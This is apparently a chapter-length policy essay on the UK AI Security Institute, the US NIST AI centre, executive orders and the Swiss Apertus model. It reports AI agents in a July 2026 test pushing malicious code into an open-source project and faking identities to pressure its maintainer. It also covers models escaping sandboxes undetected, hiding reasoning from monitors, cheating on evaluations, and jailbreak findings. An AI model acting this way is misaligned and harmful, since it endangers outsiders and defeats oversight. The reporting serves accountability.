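The genome funders settled their rule before the laboratories had done most of the work, so applicants knew the terms when they asked for money. The biosecurity board saw the flu papers after the experiments were over and the manuscripts had reached the journals, so it could recommend only publication, deletion or delay. NIH's 1976 rules on recombinant DNA also came early and, like the genome rule, won wide acceptance. But the US has reviewed pathogen research before funding it since 2017, and the dispute has grown, so early review cannot fully explain why those rules were accepted.

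The two disputes among scientists were also about different things. Olson and Venter objected to the speed of release and the quality of the genome data, though Olson favoured open access. The laboratories in effect compromised by releasing data more slowly than the principles asked. Flu researchers and their critics disagree about whether some experiments should be done at all.

Under the genome rule, sequencing centres gave up their head start and some possible patents, but received large grants and a place in the most prominent project in biology. A flu researcher who accepts restraint may lose a career's work and gets nothing in return. Everyone else gets a slightly lower chance of a pandemic, though nobody can observe the reduction. Funders can force flu researchers to comply, as the 40 paused projects show, but they have not persuaded many of them that the rule is right.

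A norm of sharing data can still work when someone outside the funder's reach ignores it. Celera kept its data private, but the public laboratories made its restrictions irrelevant by releasing the same genes. Even under a better policy, a norm of restraint is more fragile, because one laboratory that does the experiment or publishes the method can undo the caution of all the others. One developer that releases an AI model's weights can do the same, since nobody can recall the copies.

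American policy has only begun to deal with this. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal money, which earlier policies did not cover. Under the July 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report their privately funded gain-of-function work once a year. Those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal money. Stopping such research at every American institution would require an act of Congress, and no American law binds a laboratory in Rotterdam that is funded elsewhere.

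## The UK AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the British government founded the AI Safety Institute, the first state body created to test frontier AI. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched it at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce he had set up earlier that year under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In February 2025 the Labour government, elected the year before, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

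AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it resembles an in-house government laboratory more than an independent agency. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority use of government supercomputers. Its chief technology officer had led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its then interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. People with this experience know where to look for problems, but outsiders have to trust them to judge their former colleagues' models strictly.

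AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill, and only legislation could change that.

### From an agreement to a report

AISI works with companies through voluntary agreements. It announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026, and it also works with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI explained in 2024 that it cannot test every model, so in its first year it chose those likely to match or surpass the best then available.

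The company developing a model lets AISI's staff use it before the public can, sometimes with its misuse filters switched off. These filters block dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Switching them off lets staff measure what the model can do. Staff also test the safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round the model's safety rules.

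A cyber test often takes place on a range, a simulated computer network. Staff give the model a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let it work alone over many steps. They repeat the test because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They also have to decide how much computing power to allow. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit let agents solve harder tasks, so two testers with different limits could rate the same model differently. Staff also have to check how a model reached its answer, because a high score can come from cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

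AISI passes its findings to the company and briefs ministers. The company decides whether to fix anything and when to release the model. AISI publishes some of its results in posts about single models or in reports that compare many.

The Institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download them. In 2026 it found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But testing that starts after the weights are public comes too late to influence the release.

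### Models that are harder to watch

Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. To catch an agent doing something harmful, a developer often has a second model monitor its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026) drew on AISI's tests of models before release and found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI had predicted the decline in May, before it had most of this evidence.

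凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, gives figures from three of the experiments. The first measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down, using mathematics problems that AISI's researchers rated by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only those rated at about six. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have no text to check in these cases.

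In the second experiment, the researchers told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following instructions, so the result does not show how often they would hide something on their own.

In the third experiment, models were told to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. Counting every run, it escaped undetected about 16% of the time (0.36 × 0.45). If the earlier models refused less often, the gap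 between them and Mythos 5.2 is also smaller when every run is counted.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The results are therefore a warning about a trend and provide little evidence of how often a released model would escape. AISI could see the trend because several competing companies give it their models. NACA had the same advantage when it tested rival manufacturers' aircraft.

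The report also shows the limits of what AISI discloses. It includes a newer model, codenamed DERWENT, which escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, but AISI did not say who made it.

### Inspect and the institutes abroad

The strongest evidence that AISI has changed how others work is Inspect, a free software tool for testing AI models that it released in April 2024. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure that gives the model its prompts and tools, and a method of scoring the results. Inspect runs the tasks and records what happens. Another laboratory can then run the same test on a different model, or repeat the original test to check its results.

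In November 2024 AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations, and in June 2026 it published an engineering playbook with more of its own software. AISI wrote the playbook for individual researchers and for organisations that wanted to start "building their own AISI".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, and they think it could become the industry standard. Like NIST's reference materials, it spreads because few people want to build their own. A shared tool makes results easier to compare, but its users still have to decide which tests matter and what result should stop a release.

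Cavanaugh and Camilleri also count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say Britain often helped set them up. The United States announced its own institute within days of the British one, so Britain was not the only model. In 2024 a group of governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

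The network mostly works on methods. In a joint exercise in 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks, in nine languages, and AISI led the work on cyberattacks. The participants were more interested in whether testers in different countries could run the same test and agree on what they saw than in how the models scored. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue writing down best practice. AISI has also signed separate agreements with Germany and Australia. None of this binds companies, but developers have a good reason to want the institutes to agree, because they could otherwise face a different test from each of the ten.

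### What companies changed before release

AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite its parent department's annual report. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

The time AISI's staff took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement of December 2025. Every system the staff tested was still vulnerable to some method, and protection varied between companies.

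AISI deserves some credit for the improved safeguards, because its staff found vulnerabilities and reported them to the companies. But the companies also had their own safety teams and customers who wanted secure products, so the safeguards would probably have improved anyway. A count of the AISI findings that led to a fix before release would be stronger evidence of its influence. NASA kept a similar count for its aviation alerts, which showed that some corrections had begun before the alert arrived.

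### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff were comparing an old cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as testers commonly did when they wanted to measure a model's full ability.

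In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful.

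Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and some agents picked up material that earlier ones had left online, so the figures do not mean that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a fifth of its runs. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows why testers should not rely on a few runs. If a model does something in one run out of 35, a test of ten runs will miss it about three times in four.

The agents acted this way for three days before AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI's report gives several causes:

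- The agents pursued a hard task persistently and looked for routes that nobody had intended.
- Staff had set up some runs wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not succeed without exceeding its task. In other runs it had everything it needed and still misbehaved.
- Staff had allowed open internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI had accepted that risk with weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.
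- Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, because AISI had only general security monitoring.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

AISI says, accurately, that no agent broke out of its sandbox, because the internet connection was there by design. But that makes AISI more responsible for the failure.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and asked METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. By 1 October, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its work.

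In a later test, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI checked whether the model would attack outsiders in the same way. This time other AI models simulated the whole scenario, so no action reached the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Simulation is safer, but a model may behave differently if it detects signs that the scenario is simulated.

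AISI also investigated why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, and in October it traced the incident partly to failures of alignment (AISI, 2026). Alignment is how reliably a model acts as intended and stays within the limits it has been given. Anthropic analysed the incident separately. If AISI had reported only its own mistakes with the internet connection, other developers might have concluded that better network settings would solve the problem.

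The episode damaged AISI's reputation as a careful laboratory, but its response was better than the AEC's in 1971, when officials tried to keep the Idaho cooling results quiet. AISI published its errors in August, within weeks of discovering them. It had strong reasons to do so, because it had already contacted GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and other affected parties, and because Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

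### Seventeen days without new models

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

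A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to go first so it could secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that it was entitled to do so "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the government's policy with every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. It announced that only a group of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access "as quickly as possible". Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment on the White House's request. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have Mythos 5.1. On 22 September the two companies had released several other models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this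 as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

Access returned after 17 days. Even a gap that short can matter, because pre-deployment testing is only useful in the weeks before a release. The two companies had paused access because a foreign government asked them to wait, not because of a dispute with AISI, and AISI had no contract or law it could use to insist. NACA never faced this problem, because it tested aircraft from American manufacturers whose main customer was the US government.

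### A letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's influence on its own government is more direct. On 29 November 2026, its directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They believed that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control it, but stressed that they were "highly uncertain".

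The letter also says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript posted by Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned him, records the four principles Burnham set out. People must be able to control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

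The letter gave Burnham a scientific basis for his speech, from people who had tested the models themselves, but it was not his only reason for speaking, as he had also been talking to the heads of AI companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement did not say how much of this AISI would get.

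Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a power to compel them. Byrne asked whether the laboratories would follow the principles, and mentioned that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on the company's use of AI in safety work.

### Whether AISI should have legal powers

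In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the government would legislate to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Two years later the agreements were still voluntary and AISI had not gained that independence. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

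Supporters of the voluntary arrangement argue that it works because AISI is not a regulator. They say companies let its staff search unreleased models for embarrassing faults, with the filters off, because AISI cannot fine them or block a release. If it could, company lawyers would decide what AISI's staff saw, and developers might do no more than the law required. Aviation offers some support for this argument, since reports of mistakes rose roughly tenfold when pilots could send them to NASA instead of the FAA.

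The comparison with NASA's reporting scheme for pilots has limits. One pilot among thousands could stay silent without anyone noticing, but AISI deals with a handful of companies, and a refusal soon makes the news. Pilots also had legal protection. Parliament could try something similar by giving AISI a right to see models while leaving penalties to another body. It would then have to decide what AISI should do if it found something too dangerous to keep confidential, just as NASA's scheme made an exception for crimes and accidents.

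Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, but such a law might not have helped in September 2026, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. If a British statute conflicted with a request from the White House, a company might delay its British release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. Among other things, they want it to help write requirements that the national accreditation service could use to certify private firms that test AI. They also think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. Their plan would let AISI influence practice even when a developer withholds a model. But it would also make AISI responsible for deciding which firms qualify for government work, and AISI relies on goodwill that comes partly from not making such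 decisions.

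## The US centre for AI standards: from published tests to classified ones

AISI's American counterpart is a small unit inside NIST, the institute that sets federal encryption standards. The government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the new name does not mean the centre studies only very powerful systems.

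Until mid-2026 the centre tested models and published some of the results. In June an executive order moved the most sensitive testing to a classified process run by other agencies, and officials told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations.

### A voluntary framework for managing risk

NIST published its best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, before the centre was founded. The framework, which Congress had requested, is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

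Suppose a hospital wants software that flags suspicious chest X-rays. To govern the risk, the hospital decides who is responsible for the software and who can switch it off. To map the risk, staff write down the software's purpose, which patients it affects and how it could go wrong, for example by missing tumours in patients unlike those in its training data. To measure the risk, they check the software's error rate on the hospital's own scans for each group of patients. To manage the risk, they decide whether the errors are acceptable, perhaps have a radiologist read every scan as well, and keep checking once the software is in use.

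The framework breaks the four functions into about 70 outcomes, and a companion playbook suggests ways to achieve each one. In July 2024 NIST added a version for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. This version lists 12 risks, including help with making weapons and false statements that sound confident.

NIST does not inspect organisations that use its AI Risk Management Framework, and it sets no pass mark. A hospital assessing an AI tool that detects tumours, for example, decides how many missed tumours it will tolerate. This flexibility lets hospitals and AI companies use the same framework, but two organisations can follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

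State law has given the framework some weight. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to companies that find a violation through their own review and substantially follow the framework's generative AI version or a similar recognised framework. It is harder to say how much the framework has changed practice, because organisations do not have to tell NIST that they use it. NIST's web page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the framework, along with a plan for a version covering critical infrastructure.

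### Agreements with the companies

The centre needs access to a model to find out what it can do, which a framework for managing risk cannot show. Like AISI, it has no power to demand that access. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year it published the results of tests it had run jointly with the British institute on two new models, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

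The centre kept the agreements after the change of government in 2025 but renegotiated them to fit directives from the new Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says these cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research.

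There is some evidence that companies act on the centre's findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre's staff had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out web tasks for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that misled the model could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day. This account is clearer evidence of influence than a general claim that safeguards have improved, though it comes from the company that benefited.

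The centre's goals have changed along with its name. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre, including spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. The centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, adds guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It also says the centre will concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

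A body that promotes American AI has a reason to find that American models are better. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and licensed reactors. The centre's conflict is milder because it licenses nothing, but it still makes the published details of the centre's tests more important.

### One published test, of GLM-5.2

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and published a 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on 17 July. The report concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that American models were well ahead.

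The centre's staff downloaded the model's weights and ran it on their own servers, so Z.ai could not see or influence the tests. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. They ran the American models through the companies' online services. For the capability tests, they used versions that the public cannot get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off.

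The table gives some of the scores. They are percentages, and a higher score means a more capable model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
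| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench is a cyber test that awards partial credit. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that contains it and the patch that fixes it. The model then tries to build the most powerful attack it can, and the test records how far it gets, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice.

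GLM-5.2 scored about six points below GPT-5.5 on the software test SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, and 36 points below it on PortBench, a software test that the centre wrote and has kept private. Models may have seen the public problems in training, which would raise their scores. PortBench may also be harder, which would leave more room for a gap. In either case, Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of two recent versions of Claude looks too generous, because the centre found the model significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

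The centre combined 15 tests into a single scale with a method from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The abilities and difficulties are the values that best fit the results of 35 models. On the centre's chart, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has a 91% chance.

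On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A single scale assumes that all the tasks measure one underlying ability. That is doubtful for hacking and school mathematics, so the centre also made a separate scale for cyber tests. On the cyber scale, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI's own tests put the lag at four to seven months, and this agreement is reassuring because the centre has an interest in the result.

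Small choices in the set-up affected the scores. The model's mathematics results were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The centre published that prompt, its computing limits and its settings, so others can repeat much of the work. It ran several of the tests with AISI's Inspect software.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking, even when the testers used published tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack without any stated bad purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its refusals, so the tests measure only how easily it can be misused through prompts.

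### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to set up a new way of assessing AI models. They had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, but the order does not mention the centre.

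Two parts of the order concern models. The first is a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations, and a model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials early access to it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get it next. This is meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

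The director of the NSA makes the final decision on the threshold after consulting CISA and White House officials. The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. It assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. Elsewhere the order states only that developers would engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether a model is covered.

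The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March 2027, officials could have it from 30 January. The public might not get it until months later. News reports often describe the 30 days as ending at public release, which would give these partners much less time to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

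The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for AI models. But the government had other powers and used them that same month. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. A company that has seen a competitor's models restricted in this way may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

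### The halt to publication

About a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s story.

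Officials disagreed about the change. Some thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre days before.

The centre still released its GLM-5.2 report in mid-July, more than a month after the halt. That model was Chinese and its weights were already public, so the report revealed little about American companies' unreleased work. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in late 2026 the GLM-5.2 report was still the newest evaluation on the centre's page.

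The centre has continued to publish guidance on testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft the centre released in early 2026, aims to make the results of automated tests easier to reproduce. More recently, NIST announced the centre's recommendations on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. It is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI model than without one.

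This guidance may have more lasting influence than any single evaluation, because a test report goes out of date within months. But the centre's methods are easier to trust when outsiders can see it use them. The GLM-5.2 report let readers compare a developer's claims with an independent measurement. Without such reports, the public has to rely more on what companies choose to disclose.

### A framework that few people can read

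The three agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework. On 4 August officials went through a draft in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

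The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It worried that secrecy could conceal manipulation or corruption, Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later refused to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore know the framework mainly from the order that called for it.

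Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, had pointed out in June that the order did not specify which factors would determine whether a model was covered, or how much of this the public would learn. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* warned that the secrecy would undermine trust both within the United States and abroad. The NSA's role makes the problem worse, because outsiders have spent decades trying to work out whether its advice on encryption was honest.

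There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A detailed test of cyberattacks may contain working attacks, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold. These reasons do not justify hiding the rest of the process. The centre kept PortBench's tasks private but published what the test measured and how each model scored. The NSA could likewise withhold its tasks while the government published the framework's rules, the names of the participating companies and a list of the models covered.

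The order also leaves out several kinds of model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that a model qualifies based on its cyber capabilities. One that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although the centre also works on biological risk. Developers can decline to take part. Chinese companies are unlikely to volunteer, so the government will probably have to test their models after release, as the centre did with GLM-5.2. If a company used a powerful model only for its own research, there would be no release date from which to count the 30 days.

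### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

The centre's leadership also changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the government hired a new director and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, resigned in July. An official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November it still had not done so.

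ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient". He proposed $100 million in an amendment, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The bill would also give the centre its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

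In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made decisions on AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

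Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think the centre will matter more, and perhaps get more money, if its staff work near the President. A test result may do more good if it goes to someone who can delay a release than if it is published on a website. The centre also had little influence to lose, with $10 million in funding and an acting director.

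So far there is more evidence for the critics' view. Cairncross, one of the two men the officials would report to, had already helped to stop the centre's public reports, while the hoped-for money had not arrived. NACA's dealings with the Army and Navy showed that working closely with government decision-makers need not have this effect, but NACA had its own founding statute, and Congress had to agree before a president could move it. The centre has no such protection, so an administration can rename it, move its staff or change its purpose without a vote. Obernolte's bill would make at least some of that harder.

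### The accord with six companies

On 29 September 2026, after reports that AI agents had escaped their makers' control, leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration had not said how it would check that they were keeping their commitments.

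The first deadlines came on 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027 for the companies' internal controls, which are their own checks on staff and systems, such as who may approve a risky test.

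The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before there is a minimum standard to audit them against. The gap may only reflect scheduling, since an auditor needs some weeks to learn how a company works. But the companies will presumably also pay the auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to interpret the standard generously, which would be harder to do if the standard were precise.

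NIST has written precise specifications with industry for a century, but the centre has no publicly known part in the accord. Reuters says the centre has a role in the separate framework for testing models before release, without specifying what it is. The centre's new recommendations on incidents probably cover some of what the minimum standards will need. Whoever writes those standards could adopt the recommendations by name, as the housing department did with the smoke alarm standard.

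## Public laboratories that build AI models

The British and American testing bodies can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. A public laboratory that builds its own model can examine it without permission. It can also test a practice on that model, such as leaving out websites whose owners object to AI training, and measure the drawbacks. If they are small, companies have less reason to refuse to adopt the practice.

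### How two Swiss universities built Apertus

In September 2025 ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a publicly funded language model. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English.

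Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needed about:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The Apertus team's own, more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24 operations. The main run took about 6 million hours of processor time on up to 4,096 chips. Renting that time commercially at $2 an hour would cost $12 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released two months before Apertus, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, around 75 times as many.

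Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the text. The Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions of the files to everything collected since 2013, so if a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team removed its older articles too. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If a site had no such file, the team used its text.

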